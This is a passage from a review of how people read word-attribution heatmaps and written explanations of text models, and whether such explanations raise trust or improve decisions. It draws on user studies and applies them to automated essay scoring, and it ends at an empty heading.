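Even a faithful attribution doesn't help a student or translator who misreads it. Software usually displays attributions as a heatmap, in which a stronger colour means a more important word, and developers tend to assume that people will read the colours as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*.

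Fifty crowdworkers saw 150 short sentences from online reviews. The shade of red on each word supposedly showed how important it was to a sentiment model. For each sentence, the workers rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so the effect of a word's colour could be separated from the effect of the word itself. In a real explanation, these effects are hard to separate because a word like "horrible" would usually be dark.

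A given shade of red has no single correct rating, so Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings and checked whether anything besides the shade affected them. The shade had by far the largest effect. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, possibly because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade, and ratings rose gradually as the experiment went on. People also judged words against each other, so a word got a lower rating if others in its sentence were darker. One participant wondered why punctuation would matter and gave a full stop only a 3, despite its red shading.

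These biases could hide a scorer's faults. When Singla and colleagues explained an essay scorer called MANN, words like "to" and "of" received more attribution than "libraries". A teacher would probably underestimate how much attribution these short, neutral words received, and so could miss a warning sign about the scorer.

A German version with 25 participants used a fact-checking task and random shading, and it confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time. In a third experiment, 60 new participants saw real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. Word length and a word's rank within its sentence still distorted the ratings, but sentence length and time had no clear effect.

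### Corrected displays and neighbouring words

The third experiment also compared the ordinary heatmap with a bar chart and a colour-adjusted heatmap. The adjusted heatmap used the first experiment's results to lighten words that people would probably overrate and darken those they would underrate.

The bar chart removed the effect of word length, and the adjusted colours removed the drift over time. But the adjusted colours introduced a new distortion related to word length, and most of the other effects remained in both displays. People still judged words relative to each other in the bar chart, even though its bars had a fixed top and bottom. Adjusting the colours would be awkward for a regressor, because two words that each add 0.2 grade points could appear in different shades.

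The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. With random shading, a dark "New" could make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, whereas a dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Neighbours affected the ratings in both cases, but exactly how is unsettled. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should stay at the level of single words, which fits the earlier difficulty of dividing credit between "not" and "good".

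All these participants thought they were looking at classifiers. The distortions come mostly from how people read coloured text, so they would probably also affect heatmaps of a regressor's scores.

### Accepting random highlights

People may also accept randomly highlighted words as explanations. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten reviews with a sentiment classifier's predictions. The researchers highlighted the five words with the largest gradients in five reviews, and random words from outside that top five in the other five. On average, participants judged that the highlighted words strongly supported the prediction in 4.0 of the 5 reviews with gradient-based highlights and 2.6 of the 5 with random ones.

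The high acceptance of random highlights is worrying, but the survey can't show how much of it was due to the highlights. The classifier was usually right, so some people may have agreed with its predictions regardless of the highlights. The real and random highlights also appeared on different reviews, with only five reviews for each type, so a few easy reviews could account for much of the difference between them.

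### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter test of understanding is simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then guessed its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then guessed its prediction for an edited version, first without and then with an explanation. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

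On film reviews, students were right 63 percent of the time before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, and a combination of four methods raised it by 3.8. The margins of error were about 10 points, so the study could have missed a useful benefit. On a table of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points. One plausible reason is that a table has the same columns for every person, while the important words in one review may not occur in the next.

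The students gave LIME the highest average rating of any method on text, 4.8 out of 7, even though it hardly improved their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that an explanation's rating predicted whether it helped.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave participants more opportunity to learn. Their 173 crowdworkers guessed whether a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in its prediction. They could see the confidence change as they typed. After every two practice reviews with explanations came a test review without one. These are the results for a BERT classifier:

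| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Drop in confidence, practice | Drop in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 points | 10.4 points |
| Weights of a linear model | 60.5% | 22.6 points | 14.9 points |
| The same weights, plus word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 points | 23.6 points |

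No explanation clearly improved the guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit while they could see the highlights, but the benefit disappeared in the test. People who saw LIME's highlights followed them closely, making about two thirds of their first substitutions on the top fifth of highlighted words, but they lowered the model's confidence no more than people without explanations did.

The explanation that worked best came from a simpler, linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 other reviews. They listed the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each class. Unlike highlights, these lists apply to every review. A school could fit a linear model to an essay scorer's scores and list the words with the largest weights, measured in grade points. Changing those words in essays would then show whether the scorer itself responds to them.

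### Predicting a score

Lowering a classifier's confidence is close to a regression task, because people see how far a number moves. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict the output of actual regression models, which estimated flat prices from tabular data. According to Arora and colleagues, participants could do this for a linear model with two features but not for one with eight. The two models' price estimates differed by less than 15 percent for every test flat, so the difficulty probably came from the number of features. Predicting an essay's score may be harder still, because an essay has hundreds of words and the model that scores it isn't linear.

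Researchers could run a similar test on an essay scorer and measure how far people's guesses are from its scores. The test essays would have to come without attributions, because participants could otherwise add them to the baseline's score to calculate the scorer's output. Participants might also submit their own grades instead of predicting the scorer's, so the test should include many essays on which the scorer and the teachers disagree.

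A study could also ask participants to predict whether an edit would raise the score, lower it or leave it about the same. Their success would depend on both the attribution method and how they read its output. For example, someone who perfectly understood the Shapley value of 0 for "good" in "not good" would still have to guess how deleting the word changes the score, whereas occlusion measures that change directly.

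Tests with people are expensive, so some researchers use a second model to make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one such measure, the second model's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. For a regressor, the equivalent would be how much explanations reduce the second model's average error. But large language models can be poor substitutes for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that these models could often match a classifier's predictions from the task description and class names alone. Explanations made more difference when the classification was hard. A language model would probably predict many essay scores well without any explanation, because it can already grade essays.

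### Descriptions instead of colours

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, compared heatmaps with written descriptions of the same integrated-gradients scores. Some descriptions were templates that the software filled with the most important phrases. GPT-3.5 wrote the others from a list of words and their scores. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics predicted a BERT classifier's output from each text and its explanation:

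| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, film reviews | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Correct predictions, news topics | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Ease of understanding (1–7), film reviews | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Ease of understanding (1–7), news topics | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

Participants found GPT-3.5's descriptions the easiest to understand, but they made better predictions with them only on film reviews. Even that advantage may exist because GPT-3.5 knew the classifier's prediction. Feldhus and colleagues removed the label and close synonyms from its descriptions, but the remaining wording could still have revealed the prediction. The study also had no group without explanations. The sentiment of a film review is often obvious, so participants may have got many answers right from the text alone.

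GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly every time for news but only 72.5 percent of the time for film reviews, where it tended to confuse them with negative sentiment. It also once changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Newer language models may make fewer such mistakes, but getting a score's sign wrong would be serious when explaining a regressor, since a student could read that her weakest paragraph had raised her grade. A template avoids this risk because the software copies the numbers into a fixed sentence, such as "Compared with a classmate's essay that scored 3.5, your first half added 0.8 points and your second half took away 0.1."

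### Scripts that run from right to left

In some languages, readers may not be able to read the words in an explanation. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined SHAP and LIME charts in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. The attributions were correct, but the charts showed the letters of each word in the wrong order and, except in Hebrew, did not join them properly.

Zia and Malik measured the damage by running text-recognition software on labels drawn the same way, using 200 words per language. The character error rate, the number of corrections needed per character, was between 0.82 and 0.98. The plotting library, Matplotlib, caused the damage, so charts for regressors would have the same problem.

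A Matplotlib update in June 2026 reduced the error rate to 0.01 for Arabic and Persian, and brought the rates for Hebrew and Urdu close to the lowest the recognition software could achieve. But it also broke a common workaround in which programmers reorder the letters themselves, because Matplotlib now reorders them again. For Arabic, the workaround's error rate rose from 0.01 to 0.84. Zia and Malik's package works with both the old and new versions of Matplotlib, but its charts still run from left to right. They didn't test any readers, and note that only a study with native speakers could establish whether comprehension improves.

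### Sign, unit and reference value

A heatmap in shades of one colour shows which words mattered most. For a text regressor, the reader also needs to know whether each word raised or lowered the score, by how much, and relative to what baseline.

The two studies of importance ratings used heatmaps without signs, so they don't show whether people read signs correctly. Feldhus and colleagues used red and blue for opposite signs but didn't check separately whether participants understood the blue words.

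Colour is also a poor way to show amounts. If people judge each word against its neighbours, they can't tell whether the darkest one is worth 0.5 grade points or 0.05. Rescaling the colours for every essay would make this worse, because the strongest word would always be equally dark. Printing the numbers would help, and Hase and Bansal showed students LIME's weights, its constant and the predicted output. Feldhus and colleagues' participants saw little use for numerical scores, rating them about 2.5 out of 5, but those scores explained a classifier, and grade points might mean more to a student.

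The choice of reference value can change how a reader interprets the same score. For the student who scored 3.1, the attributions add up to +2.1 when the reference is an empty page, which scores 1.0, but to −0.4 when it is her classmates' essays, which average 3.5. With the empty page as the reference, the display could be almost entirely green, and she might conclude that her essay was better than most.

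None of these experiments compared displays with and without a sign, a unit or a reference value, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so for a text regressor. A simple test would be to show students the first display with and without the words "compared with an empty page", then ask them whether the essay scored above the class average.

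## Whether explanations raise trust

A student may trust an automated essay scorer more after seeing an explanation, even if the student misreads it. Developers commonly assume that explanations build trust, and researchers have tested this assumption on automated essay grading.

### Explained essay grades

Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, compared two explanations of an essay scorer against giving no explanation: a global explanation written out in full, and a statement of the scorer's accuracy. The researchers based the designs on a study of what students wanted to know and on published guidelines. Neither explanation affected the students' trust or motivation. The grade had a large influence, especially its difference from the grade students had estimated for themselves.

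A global explanation doesn't address that difference. A student who expected 4.0 and got 3.1 presumably wants to know why her own essay scored lower, and her estimate would be a natural reference value for an attribution. Conijn and colleagues didn't test this kind of explanation, so attributions might still affect trust even though their two explanations did not.

Two other experiments had more positive results. Hartmann and Hobert (2023), in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, tested different designs of a scoring interface with 245 students at a German university. Visual elements made the scoring easier to understand, even with little information on the page, which in turn made it seem more trustworthy. Combining the visual elements with further information about the AI risked overloading the students.

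In the other experiment, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (from an education conference in April 2026), disclosing the SHAP mechanism increased people's subjective trust in a language model that graded essays. Trust was highest among people with a moderate level of computational thinking (roughly, the ability to break a problem into steps a computer could follow), but the effect of disclosure did not clearly vary with that level.

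These results don't necessarily conflict, because the three experiments changed different things. Hartmann and Hobert mostly changed how the page presented the scoring, while Conijn and colleagues added general information about the scorer. People learn from a SHAP disclosure that a mathematical method can account for the scores, which might reassure them even if they never check an attribution.

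The studies also measured different outcomes. A student can find a clearly designed page trustworthy and still dispute the grade on it. In Conijn and colleagues' study, students could compare the system's grade with their own estimates, and disappointment or relief may have hidden any effect of the explanation. Researchers could separate the two influences by randomly assigning explanations to similar essays and comparing students whose grades fell short of their estimates with students whose grades didn't.

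Including a group that sees random highlights would also help. Rahimi and Jain found that people often accept such highlights as support for a prediction. If random highlights raised trust as much as real attributions did, the content of the attributions could not be the reason for the increase.

### What the pooled correlation means

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of many kinds of AI system. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies, and found a pooled correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95 percent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The paper's text also gives 0.194, but the test statistic beside it implies a much wider interval than the one reported, so 0.196 is safer to quote. The abstract calls the correlation moderate, but it is weak by the paper's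 own thresholds and corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

The narrow confidence interval describes only the average correlation. The paper's estimate of the variance between studies is 0.009, so the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.095. If they follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. Explanations may therefore hardly affect trust in some settings, perhaps including Conijn and colleagues' essay scorer.

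Whether the correlation reflects cause and effect depends on the studies behind it. If researchers show explanations to a randomly chosen half of the participants, a correlation between seeing one and trusting the system is evidence that explanations raise trust. A correlation of 0.196 would then mean the two groups differ in trust by about 0.4 standard deviations. But if survey respondents rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, the correlation could have other causes. People who already trust the system may judge its explanations more kindly, and an accurate, well-designed system may get high ratings for both.

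Combining many surveys that share the same bias gives a precise estimate that is still biased. Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability bolsters trust, but surveys may make up much of their collection, because the statistics they looked for when selecting studies included composite reliability, which describes questionnaires. They also count 30 studies that measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how those yielded comparable correlations.

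The collection may also have gaps, because Atf and Lewis searched for papers with "explainability" in the title, abstract or keywords. Conijn and colleagues' title and abstract use "explanations" and "explainable AI" instead, so a search like this could easily miss their null result.

Trust can also come from sources other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner of a tool that showed people in a Vienna district their personal carbon footprint. The participants appreciated the detailed explanation of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers rather than a company had built it. A student's trust in an essay scorer may similarly depend on who made it and why her school uses it.

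### Trusting the wrong scores

More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues (2026) showed seven teaching assistants a prototype in which GPT-4o grades student essays and gives written reasons for each criterion. Three of them liked it for formal criteria such as language and referencing style, and one said, "You can almost blindly accept it." But these three wanted to judge the content themselves.

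The assistants kept their preference for the AI's language scores even after learning from the prototype's accuracy report that these agreed less with human scores than the content scores did. Seven people are too few to show how common this is, but the assistants' trust seems to have come from their ideas about what computers are good at, and neither the written reasons nor the accuracy report corrected it.

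In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) directly measured false trust, which they define as the share of the answers a person judged correct that are actually wrong. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but could rarely check a solution. Half the AI's answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

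One group saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model, DeepSeek R1, generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
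| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results only partly support this. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, a result they attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged.

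The one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, and the two-sided arguments lowered it by 7.3 points. Both differences could be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for such a difference. The two-sided arguments look promising, and a larger study could settle whether they work.

People who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than people who saw nothing, but their false trust was lower because their acceptance of right answers rose even more. False trust also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the rates they did in the study, false trust with the one-sided argument would have been 8 percent instead of 43.9 percent. It is therefore better to report the two acceptance rates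 separately.

The participants' ratings are better evidence of unearned persuasion. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they weren't a record of how R1 reached its answers. Participants still found them helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for R1's reasoning traces. Participants accepted 87 percent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were right less often when they found it helpful (56 percent, compared with 67 percent).

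To apply this to a text regressor, researchers have to decide what counts as a wrong score. They might call a grade wrong if it is more than half a point from the average of several teachers' grades. The measured false trust would change with that tolerance, so it would make sense to report results for a few values.

### Highlights made by people

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, examined trust in highlighted text. They first had 40 people answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, either in writing or by highlighting parts of the passage. They also produced machine highlights for BERT's answers, using integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it at each layer. The human and machine highlights overlapped by only 21 percent.

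In the main experiment, 136 new participants judged whether answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers told all participants that the answers came from an AI and showed them one of several kinds of explanation or none. Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones. But the people who made the human highlights were explaining their own answers and knew nothing about BERT's calculations, so the preference is evidence of plausibility.

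Participants who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with the explanations, tended to judge the answers less accurately. The integrated-gradients highlights got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but people who saw them judged the answers most accurately. The differences in accuracy between groups were not statistically significant, so this doesn't show that lower-rated highlights are better. Pafla and colleagues see a dilemma, because a good explanation of a wrong answer can make the error harder to notice.

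The link between trust and poor performance has other possible explanations. Pafla and colleagues note that when half of the answers are wrong, doing well requires some distrust. People who notice many errors also have good reason to trust the system less, so their own accuracy could have lowered their trust rather than the other way around. With an essay scorer that is usually close to the teacher's grade, the most suspicious users might do worst.

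### Adding text to attribution displays

If people distrust attributions because they can't read them, describing them in words might help. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people and seven scenarios. Participants saw displays from five explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI language model. The displays covered models for tables, text and images.

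The written explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and they rose most among people with the least experience of such displays. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey correlation, because the researchers controlled who saw the text and when. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also received background information about each scenario, so some of the gain may come from context missing from the display.

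Truss and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that the text raised trust by making people feel that they understood the model. But the same people rated both their understanding and their trust, so anything that improved their general impression could have raised both ratings. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they neither manipulated understanding directly nor measured it objectively. In Feldhus and colleagues' study, the descriptions that people found easiest to understand didn't always help them predict the model's output.

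Higher trust in every scenario is a good result if all seven models were trustworthy. If one had been faulty, an ideal explanation would have lowered trust in it.

### Should explanations aim to raise trust?

Raising trust can be useful because people may otherwise ignore a system that would help them. *Trust, but Verify!*, an experiment with 260 students at a German university, found that the students initially trusted AI essay scoring significantly less than they trusted human examiners.

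Suppose a teacher's grades are typically off by 0.5 points and the scorer's by 0.4, with independent errors that are as often too high as too low. The average of the two grades is then typically off by only 0.32, so an explanation that persuaded a distrustful teacher to average her grades with the scorer's would make them more accurate. But if the scorer is typically off by 1.2 points, averaging increases the error from 0.5 to 0.65, and the same explanation would make her grades less accurate.

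*Trust, but Verify!* also found that having a human check the AI's scores partly made up for the lack of trust. Unlike a more persuasive explanation, such checking can improve the grades as well as trust in them. But this depends on examiners really checking, and some of the teaching assistants in Keulemans and colleagues' study were ready to accept language scores almost blindly.

Atf and Lewis argue that developers should focus on making systems trustworthy. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which developers can improve, while trust is the user's own judgment. They distinguish showing people selected information to push them to trust a system from giving them all the relevant information so that they can decide for themselves. They also quote Rudin and colleagues, who point out that people may distrust a model because they can understand it.

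A developer who chose explanations by how much they raised trust would tend to choose plausible ones over faithful ones. In Pafla and colleagues' experiment, integrated gradients would have ranked last. The developer would also reject explanations that expose real faults. If the essay scorer SkipFlow ignores most of an essay after its opening, as its attributions suggested, a teacher who sees those attributions should trust the scorer less, but a developer relying on a trust questionnaire would count that as a failure of the explanation.

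A fairer experiment would use two essay scorers, one sound and one with a planted fault, such as a large bonus for length. Teachers would rate their trust in each, with or without explanations. Successful explanations would widen the gap between the two ratings, even if average trust stayed the same.

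## Whether explanations improve decisions

A teacher may trust an essay scorer more after seeing an explanation of its score and still grade no more accurately with the scorer's help. To find out whether her grades improve, researchers have to record how she uses the scorer's output and how close her final grades are to the correct ones.

### Weight of advice

When the output is a number, researchers can measure reliance by the weight of advice. The person gives an initial estimate, sees the model's prediction and then gives a final estimate:

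w = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who first estimates 60, sees advice of 80 and revises to 75 has a weight of advice of 15/20, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

Suppose the true value is 70. The first estimate and the advice are both off by 10, and the final estimate is off by only 5. Moving halfway would have removed the error. A partial adjustment can be more accurate than both the person's first estimate and the model's advice because their errors sometimes have opposite signs. If the true value had been 90, both would have been too low, and she should have adopted the advice in full.

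She can't know in advance where the truth lies, so a sensible weight has to work on average. If her errors and the model's are independent and as often too high as too low, the weight that minimises the mean squared error is

w = s_h² / (s_h² + s_m²)

where s_h and s_m are the typical sizes of the human's and the model's errors. For the teacher who is typically off by 0.5 points, the best weight for a scorer that is off by 0.4 is 0.61, which is hardly more accurate than simple averaging. For the scorer that is off by 1.2, the best weight is only 0.15, but the combined grade is off by 0.46, which is still slightly better than the teacher alone. Simple averaging made her grades worse, so the mistake lay in the size of the adjustment. (All this assumes independence. If the teacher and the scorer both overrate long essays, no weighting removes the error they share.)

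The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can take extreme values when the two are close. Someone who starts at 60, sees 61 and moves to 63 has a weight of 3. Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. If half the participants copy the advice and half ignore it, the average weight is 0.5, as it would be if everyone went halfway, but only participants who go halfway get the benefit of combining two estimates.

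Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether people relied on the model appropriately. To test this, researchers can compare the weight people give to accurate predictions with the weight they give to inaccurate ones, and report the error of the final estimates. If an explanation raised both weights equally, it made people follow the model more but didn't help them tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

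### Measures that need a right answer

Most research on reliance counts each decision as right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three ways of doing this. The traditional approach counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. The second includes only cases in which either the person's first decision or the AI's advice was right, but not both. It measures how often people switch to the AI's right answer and how often they keep their own right answer. The third assesses whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

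None of these fits a number well. As with false trust, the result depends on how large an error still counts as right. The person who moved from 60 to 75 is an example:

| | Errors up to 5 count as right | Errors up to 4 count as right |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 60 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Advice, 80 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Final estimate, 75 | Right | Wrong |
| Traditional approach | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
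| Switching and keeping | Not counted | Not counted |
| Beneficial or detrimental | Beneficial under-reliance | Detrimental reliance |

The person halved her error in both columns. The second approach excludes the case. This makes sense for a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers must be the same. With numerical estimates, however, two wrong answers on opposite sides of the truth offer the best opportunity for improvement.

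In 20 of the 22 studies, participants in at least some experiments made a decision before they saw the advice. Measuring weight of advice also requires this initial decision. This procedure is less realistic for a teacher whose software shows the score as soon as she opens the essay. In that setting, researchers can only compare the final errors of people randomly assigned to see different displays.

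### Two experiments with prices

In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants had trouble predicting the output of an eight-feature model of flat prices. They also estimated what each flat had sold for. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Seeing the weights did not make people follow the model more closely, and it made them worse at catching its large mistakes on unusual flats, apparently because there was too much information to take in.

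This result is discouraging for attributions in general. A linear model's weights are a complete and faithful account of how it computes a price, so the result can't be blamed on a bad explanation method. Attributions for an essay scorer involve far more numbers and are less certain to be faithful. However, the linear model's inputs were a handful of features in a table, and readers may notice something odd more easily in a highlighted sentence than in a list of weights.

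In the other experiment, from *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with the help of an AI, with or without explanations of which features had led to its recommendation. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct first judgment for a wrong recommendation, and how often they abandoned a wrong first judgment for a correct one.

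When the recommendation was wrong, the explanations seemed to have opposing effects. People who found the system more transparent were less likely to adopt its mistakes. But they also tended to think the system more competent and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both views were associated with adopting more mistakes. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects when the recommendation was correct.

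Opposing effects like these could explain why so many experiments find that explanations make little difference overall. The evidence that explanations work through trust or feelings of responsibility is weaker than the evidence for their effect itself, because the researchers could randomly assign explanations but not trust or feelings of responsibility. The study also scored answers about prices only as right or wrong, so it could not detect partial shifts in people's judgments.

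### Fake reviews, beer reviews and law exams

In most experiments with text, people choose a category. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Seeing the model's prediction helped them a great deal, but explanations shown without it helped slightly.

A follow-up by Lai and colleagues in 2020 trained participants first. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that unaided participants were right 60.4 percent of the time, and those who saw the model's verdict with highlighted words were right 72.3 percent of the time. No group saw the verdict without highlights, but given the earlier result, the verdict probably accounts for most of the gain. The model alone was still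 more accurate than the people it helped.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) set a higher standard, complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. They also included the comparison that matters most here, since one group saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence and no explanation. These are some of the accuracies that Schemmer and colleagues collected from the study:

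| | Alone | AI with confidence | AI with an explanation of its top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Beer reviews | 82.0% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Law school admission questions | 58.0% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

LIME produced the explanations for the reviews, and human experts wrote those for the admission questions. People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence ratings did not reliably improve their performance. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. For an essay scorer, the equivalent of a confidence rating would be an interval, such as "4.2, give or take 0.5", and any test of attributions should include a group that sees only this interval.

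In an experiment on toxic online comments by Carton and colleagues (2020), highlights left accuracy almost unchanged (between 51.8 and 52.6 percent, compared with 52.5 for the AI's prediction alone). But people who saw highlights missed more toxic comments and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, perhaps because they skimmed the text that wasn't highlighted. With a regressor, the same habit could push everyone's estimates in one direction. For example, a teacher who reads only the passages marked as weaknesses might grade every essay too low. An average weight of advice would not reveal this bias.

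### The answer, then the explanation

Most experiments compare separate groups, but Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students answer each question alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation of it. The questions were visual puzzles, and the explanations were heatmaps or short texts written by a language model. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after students saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

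When the AI's answer was wrong, the students were right 34 percent of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. So the explanations made them more confident in their answers without helping them find the AI's errors, although 27 students are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The same researchers got a very different result with text. Eighty students answered ten questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI (ChatGPT-5) was right on six of them. Each group of 20 saw its answers in a different form:

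| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Participants who saw the AI's own explanations followed it more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. They were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60 percent. This is one of the strongest results in favour of explanations for a text task, but it needs repeating with more questions. The AI got only four questions wrong, so one or two explanations with an obvious flaw could account for much of the difference in correction rates. The explanations were also written arguments for an answer, and Cohen and colleagues did not test word attributions on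 the law questions.

### Translations that the reader can't check

The decision experiments closest to text regression are in translation, where the advice is often an automatic estimate of quality. Mehandru and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked physicians whether they would give patients machine-translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. Quality estimates helped the physicians decide which translations to rely on, but the estimates often failed to flag errors that could harm a patient. Physicians caught more of these errors when they also saw a backtranslation, the text machine-translated back into English.

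In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked people who could not read the language of a translation to decide whether to share it, first without and then with some form of feedback. People made better decisions when they saw backtranslations, explanations written by a language model, or tables of questions with answers taken from the original and the translation, but not when they saw the errors highlighted. The tables helped more than the explanations.

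Attributions of a translation score would normally be shown as highlights, so this is a warning for anyone who plans to show them to the public. A patient who sees a red word in a language she can't read can infer that something may be wrong, but not whether the mistake concerns the dose or a comma. A professional translator could use the same highlight immediately.

### When the explanation is wrong

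An AI can give a good answer and a bad explanation of it. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that measures reliance separately for correct and incorrect explanations. In Morrison and colleagues' *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, 136 people with different levels of expertise identified bird species. Both the incorrect explanations and the participants' expertise affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help.

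The task used pictures, but the same problem applies to attributions. Suppose a model correctly scores an essay 4.2, and gradient times input assigns a large negative value to the essay's best paragraph. A careful teacher might reject the correct score for that reason. If the attribution is faithful, she is right to distrust the model even though this score is correct. If it isn't, the attribution has misled her into rejecting a useful score. Experiments on decisions can't distinguish these cases unless the researchers also test whether the attributions are faithful to the model.

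### Pooled results

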